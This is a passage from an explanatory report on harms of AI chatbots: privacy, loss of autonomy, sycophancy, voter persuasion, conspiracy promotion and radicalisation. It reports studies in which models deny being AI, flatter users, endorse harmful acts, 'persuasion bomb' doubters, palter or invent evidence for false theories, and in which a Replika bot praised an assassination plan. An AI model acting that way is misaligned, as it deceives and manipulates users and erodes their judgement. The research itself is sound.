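The delay also makes these harms hard to study. Researchers can count what people disclose in a 20-minute trial, but they would have to follow those people for years to find out what harm resulted. Even then, a victim of identity theft would rarely know whether the thief had used a chatbot conversation, a hacked shop or an old social media post. There is good evidence that chatbots can increase disclosure and that strangers sometimes get hold of conversations, but nobody has measured how often disclosures encouraged by chatbots later harm people.

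What a user tells a chatbot may also hurt other people. In the trial, one participant asked the friendly chatbot for advice about a honeymoon. It asked how the couple had met, and the participant explained that they were 16 at the time and that their mother still opposed the marriage. Another participant gave names, addresses and occupations while discussing relationships with siblings. The mother and the siblings had no chance to object, and they can't delete a conversation they don't know about. Someone asking for help with a friend's suicidal thoughts or a partner's affair could expose something far more serious.

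### Is it a fair exchange?

Many users would say they disclose things willingly because they get better help, and they are often right. Advice about a rash, a divorce or a tax bill improves when the adviser knows the details. One participant in the trial planned to follow some of the friendly chatbot's suggestions in real life. A chatbot that accepted no personal information would be safer but much less useful.

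The argument that a chatbot needs private information to help someone is most convincing when it is true. One participant who wanted to change jobs expected questions about their skills, but the chatbot asked for their name and age. A name seems unlikely to improve career advice. Users can easily spot such questions when a chatbot asks them bluntly. The friendly chatbot's questions followed from the conversation, so they seemed relevant even when the answers weren't needed.

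People can also be willing to share information without giving informed consent, which requires knowing who will receive the information, what they will use it for, how long they will keep it and roughly what a model could infer from it. The result with the form suggests that many people decline when openly offered personalisation in exchange for their data, though some may just dislike forms. Someone who understands a clear advertising setting and leaves it on has consented to that use of their data, but not to an employee reading their messages or to being falsely promised confidentiality.

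People also need to know whether they are talking to a machine. This matters for privacy because someone who thinks they are talking to a human support agent may assume that only that agent will remember the conversation. The AI Security Institute's *RealityTest* measures whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when users ask, in five languages and in text and speech. Asking may not help if the operator is dishonest, since the models that Gressel and colleagues told to pose as human always denied being AI.

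Users can get much of the benefit while sharing less private information. For example, a chatbot can usually give equally good advice about a difficult sister without knowing her name, address or employer. Leaving out these details protects the sister more than the user, whose account may already be linked to a name and an email address.

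## Does it weaken people's ability to decide for themselves?

Someone who tells a chatbot all about a difficult relationship may also start to let it decide what to do. El-Sayed and colleagues classify the possible damage as autonomy harm, which can take three forms. In *cognitive detachment*, people know less and less about their own situation. In *cognitive deskilling*, the quality of their thinking declines. In *cognitive inertia*, they become habitually reluctant to think things through, even when they still could.

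Suppose a woman asks a chatbot about every decision in her relationship, from how to answer a text message to whether to move in together. The chatbot knows her partner only from her descriptions. If she asks it instead of him why he was quiet at dinner, she may never learn that he was worried about his job, and she bases her next decision on a guess, which is a form of detachment. If the chatbot also writes her apologies, she gets less practice at finding her own words and may do worse in an argument when she can't look at her phone, which is deskilling. Inertia sets in if, after a year, she might still be able to work out whether she wants to spend Christmas with his parents but no longer tries because asking has become so easy.

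In El-Sayed and colleagues' example, an AI manipulates users into relying on it. But the woman could end up in the same position without being manipulated, because the advice was convenient and often good.

### Signs of it in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for this kind of reliance in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic. In the paper, a person is "situationally disempowered" to the extent that they have inaccurate beliefs about reality, make value judgements that aren't authentically their own, or act in ways that don't fit their values.

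One example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might convince the person that the forest is degraded scrubland. It might pressure them into ranking economic needs above wildlife when they don't see it that way. Or it might draft a public comment for them that doesn't express their view.

A transcript rarely shows what someone values, so the team mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. Claude Haiku 4.5 filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model, then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on three scales: whether the chatbot could distort the user's beliefs, whether the user left moral judgements to it, and whether the user left value-laden decisions or actions to it.

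Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential to distort beliefs, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). But moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those about software development. It was also more common when users were vulnerable, were emotionally attached to the chatbot or dependent on it, or treated it as an authority.

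Much like the woman in the example, some users had Claude write romantic messages over dozens of exchanges, with emojis and instructions on how many hours to wait before replying, and appeared to send them almost unchanged. In 0.018% of conversations, the team found signs that the user had actually acted against their own values. Some of these users regretted sending a message Claude had drafted, saying things like "it wasn't me". In another 0.048%, users seemed to have adopted a false belief.

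These rates are rough. In the team's main check, Opus 4.5 came within one severity level of human raters more than 95% of the time, which is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. Small errors also matter a lot when severe cases are this rare. If the model wrongly rated one in 2,000 harmless conversations as severe, about two thirds of the severe belief cases would be false alarms. The rates could also be too low, because the team examined each conversation in isolation and would have missed a habit that built up over months, and because most people who regret taking advice probably don't go back to tell the chatbot.

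Sharma and colleagues also analysed more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a higher share of thumbs up than average on all three scales. The share was also above average when users appeared to have adopted a false belief, presumably because they didn't know it was false. It was well below average when users had acted against their values, partly because the team identified many of these cases by expressions of regret.

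Developers often train chatbots on ratings like these, so training could reward disempowering replies. The team tested this with a preference model, a program used in training to predict which replies people will like. Selecting the replies it scored highest did not make disempowering replies much more or less common. Disempowerment potential in the rated conversations rose during the year, but the team could not tell whether the cause was new models, different users or people becoming more willing to confide in Claude.

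### Advice that takes the user's side

People often ask for advice about a conflict because they want an outside view. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots provide one. They gave 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini and Llama 3, thousands of personal questions and counted how often each model endorsed what the user had done or planned to do. On average, the models did so 49% more often than people did.

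The researchers also used 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask strangers whether they were in the wrong. Forum members had judged the poster to be in the wrong in all 2,000 cases, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of them. The models also endorsed 47% of statements about harmful conduct, such as forging a former supervisor's signature.

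These percentages exclude replies that neither clearly endorsed nor clearly rejected the action. The typical model took a clear position on only 1,432 of the 6,560 harmful statements, so it endorsed roughly one in ten of the full set. That is much less alarming than 47%, but still a lot for statements about deception and lawbreaking.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans to test how such replies affect people. They randomly assigned each participant an AI that either affirmed the participant's side of a conflict or disapproved of it. The table shows how much higher or lower the affirmed group scored on scales from 1 to 7.

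| Participants | Conflict | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| 804 | Imagined; the reply was warm or machine-like | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| 801 | Imagined; the reply supposedly came from a human or an AI | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| 800 | Their own, discussed with a chatbot over eight turns | +1.04 | −0.49 |

When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 50% of the affirmed group apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others. Neither a warm tone nor the belief that the advice came from an AI made a detectable difference to these effects, although that belief lowered people's trust in the advice.

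Participants also rated the affirming AI's replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. They often described it as "objective" or "fair", and those who saw their AI adviser as more objective were swayed more.

It is less clear whether affirmation made anyone's judgement worse. The experiments had no neutral group, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. Some of the gap may come from the disapproving AI making people more apologetic. Nobody knows who was right in the real conflicts either, and someone whose partner has treated them badly may be wise not to apologise. But affirming replies were much less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which someone in a conflict is likely to be missing. Leaving it out could plausibly lead to cognitive detachment.

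### When people try to check the answer

Someone who doubts an answer can question the chatbot about it. Companies depend on this when they keep a "human in the loop" to check the AI's work. Walsh, in *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*, describes a study of how well such checks work. Researchers logged 4,339 prompts from 72 Boston Consulting Group employees who were using GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands to invest in.

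When the consultants questioned its recommendation, GPT-4 first gave more statistics to support it. If they pressed further, it apologised, flattered them and assured them of its effort, but kept to its recommendation. If they continued, it used a wider range of appeals to its credibility, to logic and to its rapport with them. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing". MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* adds that the model sent large amounts of data and analysis that nobody had asked for, which could overwhelm users and lead them to override their own expertise. Dense information also did the most to make models persuasive about politics.

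A purely sycophantic model would presumably have given in, but GPT-4 combined sycophancy with resistance. It told consultants "You are correct in your assessment" while defending its original conclusion, so they could feel heard even though the conclusion had not changed.

Stephen Downes, a specialist in online learning, objects that GPT-4 dates from 2023 and that the task may not have a correct answer. The second point matters because defending a recommendation is a fault only if the recommendation is wrong or poorly supported. A model that abandoned every answer when questioned would be no easier to check. Walsh writes that GPT-4 pushed its suggestions even when they were wrong, but no one can tell from a message log whether a consultant who accepted one had been worn down or had heard a good argument. The researchers' advice to check facts outside the chat seems sensible in either case.

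### Skill and persistence after the AI is gone

People need some skill of their own, and the patience to use it, to judge an adviser's answer. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested both in three randomised experiments with 1,222 Americans. Participants worked through a series of problems either alone or with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had given GPT-5 the solutions, so participants could get one by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed GPT-5 without warning and gave everyone the same three final problems, which they could attempt or skip. The table shows the results on those three problems, excluding people who failed an attention check or couldn't do the basic task.

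| Task | Solved: had used AI | Solved: had worked alone | Skipped: had used AI | Skipped: had worked alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions (305 people) | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design (585 people) | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension (168 people) | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. It excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but weak participants with GPT-5 could pass that test by copying its answers. The second experiment chose participants by a test they took before using any AI, and the gap in problems solved shrank from 17 points to 6. That gap is still unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference in skipping was small enough that it could be.

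How people used the AI seems to matter. In the second experiment, 61% of those with GPT-5 said they had mainly asked for answers. They later solved 65% of the problems and skipped 13%. The 27% who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76% and skipped 5%, about the same as people who had worked alone. Participants chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for hints may have been more motivated, although the groups had performed similarly on the earlier test. Liu and colleagues also cite an earlier trial in which GPT-4 harmed high school students' later performance in mathematics, but a version of it designed as a tutor did less harm.

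The experiments don't show that people lost a skill they already had. Those who copied answers missed about ten minutes of practice that the others got, which could explain most of the difference in problems solved. The skipped problems are better evidence of inertia, because people can skip problems they are able to solve. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, so working alone feels like more effort. But participants earned the same whether they tried or not, and they were tested right after losing access to the AI, so the experiments don't show how long the effect lasts.

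*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a similar pattern with logic puzzles. Participants used AI more when access was cheaper, and those who requested it did worse once they no longer had access. Here too, people who were struggling may have been more likely to ask for help.

Over longer periods, AI may harm some learners and help others. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) followed 10,419 people on the programming practice site Codeforces from 2018 to 2025. The site doesn't enforce limits on AI, so someone who learns from AI and someone who only copies its output can produce the same code. Yao compared the site's records with the entry lists of two elite competitions that ban AI and supervise contestants in person. The results suggest that people who use AI alongside practice get through the qualifying rounds, while those who use it instead of practising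 do not. Yao inferred this from the records and could not observe how each person used AI.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) cautions that current evidence doesn't prove that AI is eroding learning at scale. Experiments can measure whether people learn, but only in small groups. Companies' usage data cover millions of people but show only what they produce with AI. Better design might limit the damage. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports that people hand less of their thinking to an AI when they get feedback that makes them reflect on how they think (metacognitive feedback).

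All these experiments used tasks with right answers, such as fractions and puzzles, so they are weak evidence about decisions like whether the woman should move in with her partner. She might lose confidence in her own judgement in much the same way, but nobody has tested this over the months it would probably take.

### Is it reasonable to rely on a better adviser?

People rely on doctors, accountants and satellite navigation, and usually they are right to. If a chatbot gives better advice than someone could work out alone, it would be strange to refuse it just to stay independent. Sharma and colleagues accept much of this argument. In their view, losing a skill disempowers people only if they need it to see the world accurately, to sense what matters to them or to act on their values. For example, they don't think someone who has GPS is less empowered because they can no longer navigate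 by the stars.

The usual reply is that relying on an adviser is fine as long as the person can judge the advice, refuse it and correct it. A driver can do all three, because arriving at the wrong street makes the mistake obvious. The woman who leaves her partner on a chatbot's advice never finds out what would have happened if she had stayed. She can't judge the advice by how good it felt, because Cheng's participants preferred the AI that took their side. If she challenges it, she may get more arguments for the same conclusion, as the consultants did. Refusing its advice is harder if she has lost the habit of deciding without it.

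But this reply is too demanding if it applies to each person separately. Most patients can't judge a surgeon's technique or correct it, yet their trust is reasonable because other people check surgeons through training, licensing and second opinions. Sharma and colleagues make the related point that doctors' power over patients is one reason medicine requires so much ethical training. So someone must be able to catch the adviser's mistakes, even if the person being advised can't. In a private conversation about a relationship, that someone is usually the user, because nobody else sees the advice.

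The harm also depends on whether the person ever had the skill. An adult who understands fractions loses little by using a calculator. Liu and colleagues point out that a child who never learns fractions will struggle with algebra later, so the same tool can do the child much more harm.

For questions of value, it is less clear what a "better" adviser would be. A chatbot might know more than the woman about how couples cope with living together, but whether she should move in also depends on what she wants from her life. Sharma and colleagues argue that people have to discover their values for themselves, so even a well-intentioned verdict from an AI can disempower them.

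This view can be taken too far. Sharma and colleagues rate it as a warning sign when a model calls someone's partner abusive and tells the user to leave. If the partner is abusive, a good friend might say the same, and asking the user to reflect on their values could cause a dangerous delay. Sharma and colleagues agree that safety should come first in an acute crisis. They also accept that people sometimes choose to defer to others, and that the high ratings could reflect "a robust human desire to defer".

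The amount of advice someone takes is therefore a poor measure of harm to their autonomy. The woman could ask a chatbot about fifty text messages with very little harm, as long as she still talks to her partner and sometimes ignores its suggestions. Asking it just once whether to leave him could do much more harm if she accepts an answer based on her side of the story and has nobody else to ask.

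## Can it shift votes, spread false beliefs or radicalise people?

A chatbot user who votes on false information, spreads a conspiracy theory or attacks a stranger can hurt people who have never used a chatbot, whereas one who takes its bad advice about a relationship mainly hurts themselves and the people close to them. Large experiments show that chatbots can change how people say they will vote and whether they believe conspiracy theories, but the evidence on radicalisation consists only of individual cases.

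### Votes

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested whether chatbots could change voting intentions during three real election campaigns. *Nature* published their paper, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, in December 2025. In the American experiment, about two months before the 2024 presidential election, 2,306 people rated their support for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. They also explained their preferences in writing, and the researchers gave these explanations to the chatbot, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can Chatting With an AI Bot Shift Our Political Beliefs?*

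The researchers then randomly assigned each person a chatbot that argued for one of the two candidates. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that they told the chatbot to be positive, respectful and factual, and to acknowledge the person's views. They ran similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada, where the chatbot argued for Mark Carney or Pierre Poilievre, and in Poland, where it argued for Rafał Trzaskowski or Karol Nawrocki.

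The table shows how far the chatbots moved people who initially favoured the other side. The shifts come from Waldron (2026), *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, and the last column comes from press coverage quoted in Briefly's *Chatbots Are Surprisingly Effective at Swaying Voters*.

| Election | Participants | Shift towards the chatbot's candidate (points) | Changed their intended vote |
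|---|---|---|---|
| United States, chatbot for Harris | 2,306 across both American groups | 3.9 | 1 in 21 |
| United States, chatbot for Trump | As above | 1.5 | 1 in 35 |
| Canada | 1,530 | About 10 | About 1 in 10 |
| Poland | 2,118 | About 10 | About 1 in 10 |

Even the 3.9-point shift was about four times the effect of traditional advertisements tested during the 2016 and 2020 American elections. The effects may have been smaller in the United States because most voters had had years to make up their minds about Trump. Much of the effect remained a month after the American experiment.

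Here too, the chatbots persuaded people mainly with facts. They were more persuasive when they discussed policies than when they discussed the candidates' personalities. When the researchers stopped a model from using facts, it became far less persuasive.

Most of the claims were accurate, but in all three countries the chatbots made more false claims when they argued for the right-leaning candidate, despite instructions to stick to facts. The researchers checked the claims with an AI system, which they validated against professional fact-checkers. Politically balanced groups of ordinary people also found the difference, so bias in the AI checker is unlikely to explain it. In a commentary on the paper, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai suggest that the difference arises because the models have more information about some political positions than others.

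Changing someone's vote is a political harm only if the chatbot misleads the voter or steers them to a candidate who opposes what they care about. David Rand, a senior member of the team, points out that a chatbot can also mislead people with accurate claims by leaving out important facts. The experiments measured how far people's views moved and how accurate the claims were, but could not show whether people ended up with a candidate who suited them better.

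Voters also ask ordinary chatbots for advice, with no campaign involved. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) reported just before the American midterm elections that chatbots were getting facts about voting wrong and recommending candidates. In a Pew Research Center survey, about half of American adults said they used chatbots, and about 42% of those users said they searched for information with them. Someone given the wrong registration deadline could lose their chance to vote, even if the chatbot didn't change their opinions.

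### False beliefs

True claims usually have better evidence behind them, which might make it easier for a chatbot to correct a false belief than to spread one. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each person named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers kept only people who gave ratings between 25 and 75, then randomly assigned each of them a model that argued for or against the theory. The conversations typically lasted five to ten minutes.

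An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false and only 2% true, so a model that argued for a theory was nearly always promoting a falsehood. The study had no control group, because earlier studies of this kind had found almost no change in belief among people who chatted with an AI about something else.

In the table, a claim counts as false if the fact-checking system gave it less than 40 out of 100 for accuracy.

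| Model | Instructions about evidence | Change in belief when arguing for the theory | Change in belief when arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | May invent it | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | May invent it | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard GPT-4o | Must be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | May invent it | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
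| Gemini 3 Pro | May invent it | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | May invent it | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

When GPT-4o was free to invent evidence, it was about as persuasive arguing for the theory as against it. Removing its safeguards made little difference, because the standard version argued for the theory in 97% of conversations anyway. In the first experiment, arguing for the truth still produced large shifts more often, which the averages don't show. Of the people who heard arguments against their theory, 16% moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for it.

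In the first two experiments, people also rated the model that promoted the theory as more informative and less adversarial than the one that argued against it, and thought its arguments were stronger. This may be because it agreed with something they already half believed. But when the researchers pooled the conversations from all four experiments in which the models followed instructions, the ratings slightly favoured the models that argued against the theory, so this result is uncertain.

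When the researchers in the fourth experiment also told GPT-5.2 to promote a conspiracy theory, it argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations, and people's belief fell by 14.0 points on average. A developer can therefore build a capable model that resists this kind of misuse, but the other three recent models promoted the theories in 88% to 97% of conversations.

### What an accuracy rule can and can't do

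Requiring GPT-4o to be accurate reduced its ability to promote conspiracy theories by roughly two thirds and left its ability to debunk them about the same. Part of the reduction came from the roughly 15% of conversations in which the model did not argue for the theory at all. Often it started with accurate facts and ended up arguing against it, and in these conversations belief in the theory fell by 14.4 points.

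When the model did argue for the theory, it kept 64% of its usual effect. It did this partly by choosing facts that suggested a false conclusion, which Costello and colleagues call paltering. For example, a model could truthfully say that the American government has run secret experiments on its own citizens, and let the user conclude that aircraft are spraying them with chemicals. A fact-checker checking each line of the conversation would find no errors. This could still be manipulation under El-Sayed and colleagues' definition, because the selection misrepresents the evidence as a whole.

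A rule about accuracy is therefore worth having, but it protects people better from invented evidence than from one-sided evidence. It also works only if the person writing the model's instructions includes it. Costello and colleagues included the rule, but someone who wanted to spread a conspiracy theory would leave it out.

### Correction and sharing

After each conversation that promoted a theory, the researchers told the participant that the AI had probably given them false information. A second AI then rebutted the false claims. In the first experiment, the correction lowered belief by 19.2 points, which left people 5.8 points less convinced than at the start. One participant began 49% confident that the government was using aircraft trails to control behaviour. Their confidence rose to 99% after GPT-4o argued for the idea and dropped to 10% after the correction.

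This is encouraging, but few people outside an experiment would get such a correction. It came immediately, from a system that had read the whole conversation, with a warning that the first AI had misled the participants. Someone who picks up a false belief from a chatbot at home may never hear a rebuttal, or may hear one months later from a source they distrust. The experiments can't show how long the false beliefs would have lasted, because leaving them uncorrected would have been unethical.

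The fourth experiment, with 1,272 participants, also tested whether people would spread what they had come to believe. Participants wrote an imaginary social media post about the theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to post it. When a model argued against the theory, the proportion of people willing to post in support of it fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the proportion willing to post against it rose by 22.2 points.

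Arguing for the theory had much less effect. Support for the theory in posts that people would share rose by about 9 points with Claude and Grok and 4 points with Gemini, and any of these increases could be due to chance. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are careful about what they post because sharing falsehoods can damage their reputation. If so, chatbots may change many private beliefs without causing a similar rise in false posts.

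The posts were imaginary, although earlier research suggests that what people say they would share is a reasonable guide to what they do share. A false belief can also do harm without being posted. A parent who comes to distrust vaccines might refuse one for their child and never mention it online. All the participants were unsure to begin with, so we can't tell from the experiments how easily a chatbot could convert a firm sceptic or make a firm believer more extreme.

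### Radicalisation

Radicalisation is the process by which someone comes to support or commit violence for a political or ideological cause. The fear is that a chatbot could validate a person's grievances, isolate them from people who disagree, and so lead them to act. Suppose a young man loses his job and blames immigrants. A sycophantic chatbot agrees that he has a right to be angry and adds reasons he hadn't thought of. His friends argue with him, so he talks to them less and to the chatbot more, and hears fewer objections. When he starts to write about revenge, the chatbot keeps agreeing, and he begins to see violence as reasonable.

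An extremist group could also build a chatbot to radicalise people. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, describes chatbots that could tailor a radical message to each recruit's grievances, so that human recruiters would only need to vet people at the end. This could let a group approach far more people at once and shorten the time between a recruit's first contact and an attack.

There is some evidence for the separate steps. Moore and colleagues found in chat logs that chatbots often validate what people tell them, sometimes including violent thoughts. The evidence on isolation is mixed. The best experiments on action involve signing petitions and giving away small sums, which are legal and take little effort or money. There are individual cases but no controlled evidence of a chatbot leading someone through the whole path, and researchers could not ethically run that experiment.

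The best-documented case is Jaswant Singh Chail's. On Christmas Day 2021, when he was 19, he got into the private grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow and told a police officer he was there to kill the Queen. He had spent much of that month talking to Sarai, a companion he had created on the app Replika. When he told it that he was an assassin, it replied, "I'm impressed" (Jersey Evening Post, *Star Wars fan encouraged to kill late Queen by AI chatbot*). When he said that his purpose was to assassinate the Queen, it replied, "That's very wise" (Melley, 2023, *UK man encouraged by an AI chatbot to kill Queen Elizabeth II*). He pleaded guilty, and the judge sentenced him to nine years in custody, with treatment in a secure hospital first.

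The judge's sentencing remarks in *R v Chail* (Hilliard, 2023) describe a more complicated case than the headlines did. Chail thought of the plan early in 2021, mainly as revenge for the 1919 massacre at Amritsar, where British troops killed hundreds of Indians. He bought the crossbow on 9 November and joined Replika on 2 December, so the chatbot can't have given him the idea. He was also already isolated. His twin sister had left for university the year before, and he was struggling to find settled work.

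The chatbot may still have strengthened his resolve. A psychiatrist who treated him thought his loneliness and depression had made him particularly vulnerable to its encouragement. The prosecution's psychiatrist disagreed with much of the rest of the diagnosis but also thought the chatbot may have reinforced his intentions. Chail wrote in his journal that he had been lying to almost everyone except Sarai, and a friend who heard what he told the chatbot might have called the police.

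But the chatbot also told him that his purpose was to live. Chail told police that he remembered this while hiding in the grounds and gave himself up because of it. The judge accepted this explanation. The chatbot may therefore have contributed to both his going to Windsor and his surrender.

### AI in extremist propaganda

In September 2026, the Counter-Terrorism Committee Executive Directorate (CTED), which supports the UN Security Council's work on terrorism, published a report on terrorist propaganda. According to Global Issues' *Terrorist propaganda is outpacing global efforts to stop it, UN report finds* (2026), CTED lists AI as one of several new trends, alongside recruitment through video games and the spread of extremely violent footage. CTED also warns of an "acceleration gap" because terrorist groups change their methods faster than governments can change their laws.

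Natalia Gherman, the head of the UN's counter-terrorism directorate (CTED), told the Security Council that extremists were using social media and games to find vulnerable people, especially the young, and that AI was adding speed, scale and precision (Xinhua, *Terrorism becomes more fragmented and diffuse*, 2026).

In most known cases, extremists have used AI to produce propaganda rather than to converse with recruits. CREST's *Technology evolves the tactics* describes AI-generated newsreaders who present material for Islamic State in several languages. These broadcasts could help a group reach more people, but they don't answer viewers' objections as a chatbot can.

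Extremists have also been slower to adopt AI than many governments feared. Wells (2025), in *Mapping Terrorist AI Use*, finds that they have mostly used it to improve what they were already doing. Blasiak (2025), in *Malicious Use of AI and the Race to Respond*, reports that some are looking into using chatbots to radicalise people, but that most of their uses of AI are still exploratory. Both wrote a year before the CTED report, so this may have changed. None of this work measures how many people joined a group or committed violence because of AI.

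### Prejudice and isolation

A chatbot could also divide people without making anyone violent. If someone complains about a neighbour's noise and mentions that the neighbour is foreign, a chatbot that agrees too readily might lead them to think badly of foreigners in general.

The conspiracy experiments give some indirect support for this concern. When the AI persuaded people to believe one theory, they also became more inclined to believe others that the conversation hadn't mentioned. Many conspiracy theories blame an ethnic or religious group, so a conversation about one subject could plausibly increase prejudice that the user never brought up. But Costello and colleagues didn't measure prejudice, and arguing against one theory also weakened belief in others, so a chatbot might reduce prejudice too.

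The experiments by Cheng and colleagues suggest that a chatbot can damage a relationship already in trouble by taking the user's side, but the month-long trials by Fang's and Kirk's teams don't establish that chatbots make people withdraw from everyone.

### Why is there so little sign of mass persuasion?

Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that there is no evidence of AI persuasion having effects outside studies. We might expect to see effects by now if AI can beat champion debaters and any campaign or intelligence agency can use it. Tadepalli's explanation for the lack of evidence is that AI systems "can out-debate you, but they can't make you listen". Linch (2026) agrees in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* that AI systems probably don't outperform professionals in the real world, but adds that this is surprisingly hard to know.

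*AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) gives a similar explanation. Researchers pay participants to talk to a chatbot, but a campaign has to win people's attention, which Simon considers harder than persuading them once they are listening. Changing a view that someone already holds is harder still. Rand, who helped run the voting experiments, also says that getting people to engage with a chatbot is "a high bar to clear".

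A chatbot's effect on an election depends heavily on how many voters talk to it, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose half of a state's 5 million voters oppose a candidate, and the candidate's campaign gets 1% of them, or 25,000 people, to have a full conversation with its chatbot. If one in 21 switches sides, as in the pro-Harris experiment, the candidate gains about 1,200 votes and the rival loses as many. That changes the margin by about 0.05 percentage points, which would decide only an extremely close race. If half of the opponents had the conversation, the margin would change by about 2.4 points, but no campaign could realistically expect that many conversations.

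The need to reach people also keeps the cost up. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the price of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. At those rates AI would be useful to a campaign but would not give it a new kind of power, since a campaign with $1 million could persuade about 13,000 to 21,000 voters instead of 10,000.

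Distrust and competition probably limit the effects as well. People may be warier of a message from a campaign than of one in a university study. But the participants in the voting experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them, and many were still persuaded, so suspicion does not fully protect people. In a real election, voters also hear from the other side, their friends and the news. If both parties use equally good chatbots, much of the effect could cancel out.

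### What the 2026 midterms can tell us

American campaigns used persuasive chatbots before the midterm elections of November 2026. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes AI agents that could hold thousands of text conversations with voters in a day. The agents recorded what voters cared about and sometimes tried to change their minds. Ace Parsi, a West Virginia Democrat who calls himself "personally pretty against AI", used them in his campaign.

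It is unclear whether the messages worked. According to NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026), some people in the political texting industry expect AI to transform campaigns, while others think political texts are annoying and AI won't improve them. These reports show that campaigns used the technology, but not that it changed any votes. The election result can't show this either, because campaigns chose where to use AI and many other things also affected the vote. A campaign could find out by randomly choosing which voters to text and then comparing the two groups.

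Absence of evidence counts against an effect only if the effect would probably have left evidence. Suppose someone starts out thinking it equally likely that AI persuasion is or isn't changing elections. If it were moving results by ten points, they might expect an 80% chance of seeing clear signs by now. If it weren't, there might be a 5% chance of a false alarm. Seeing no signs should then lower their estimate from 50% to about 17%. But if the suspected effect were only a fraction of a point, with perhaps a 10% chance of being noticed, the same silence should lower it only to about 49%. (These numbers are invented to show the reasoning.)

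Tadepalli's argument is therefore strong against the claim that AI is already swinging elections by large margins. It is much weaker against claims of small effects, or of harms too rare to show up in national figures, such as a chatbot encouraging someone towards violence.

The argument about attention applies only to campaigns that have to interrupt people. Millions of people already bring their questions to chatbots and want to hear the answers. If a widely used assistant leaned towards one party, its developer would not have to buy anyone's attention, and no rival campaign would be there to reply. A slight lean might be hard for any one user to notice, even if it affected many votes.

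## Why might the same persuasion help one person and harm another?

A chatbot that persuades people to track their calories could help one user reach a healthy weight and lead another, who is already underweight, to lose more weight. El-Sayed and colleagues use this example to explain why AI companies' usual approach of banning content such as encouragement to self-harm doesn't prevent every harm from persuasion. They think these bans work well in clear-cut cases. But counting calories is ordinary health advice, and nothing in the message shows whether it will hurt the reader.

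The example supports a general argument that harm from persuasion is unpredictable:

1. A persuasive message causes outcome harm only if it changes what someone believes or does, and the change leaves them worse off.
2. Both of these things depend on the person, the setting and the moment.
3. The people who write a chatbot's rules do so in advance, without knowing who will use it, where or when.
4. Therefore, no rule about what a chatbot may say can separate harmful persuasion from harmless persuasion in every case.

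El-Sayed and colleagues are more cautious, writing that harm is "sometimes difficult to foresee" and that outcome harm is "highly contextual". The argument also doesn't cover process harm, since a guilt trip can be wrong whatever its outcome.

### Is the calorie example realistic?

The nearest evidence comes from calorie-counting apps such as MyFitnessPal, which predate chatbot advice. In *Effects of diet and fitness apps on eating disorder behaviours*, Eikey (2021) interviewed 24 participants for a study of university women with eating disorders. They reported that the apps triggered their symptoms or made them worse, partly by focusing heavily on numbers.

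*Associations Between the Use of Fitness and Diet Tracking Technology and Disordered Eating Behaviour* (Moody, Ross and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 27 studies. Seven of the eight surveys that used an overall measure of disordered eating found more of it among people who used trackers. At one eating disorder clinic, 83% of 78 MyFitnessPal users thought the app had contributed at least somewhat to their illness. However, people who already worry about their weight are probably more likely to download a calorie counter, and the trials found no such harm. Students assigned to use MyFitnessPal for a month had no more disordered eating than those who didn't use it, and a year-long trial in a weight-loss programme had a similar result.

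The trials suggest that calorie tracking is fairly safe for most people over a few weeks or months. But they tended to exclude people at high risk of an eating disorder, who are the people the calorie example is about, so they leave open whether tracking harms them.

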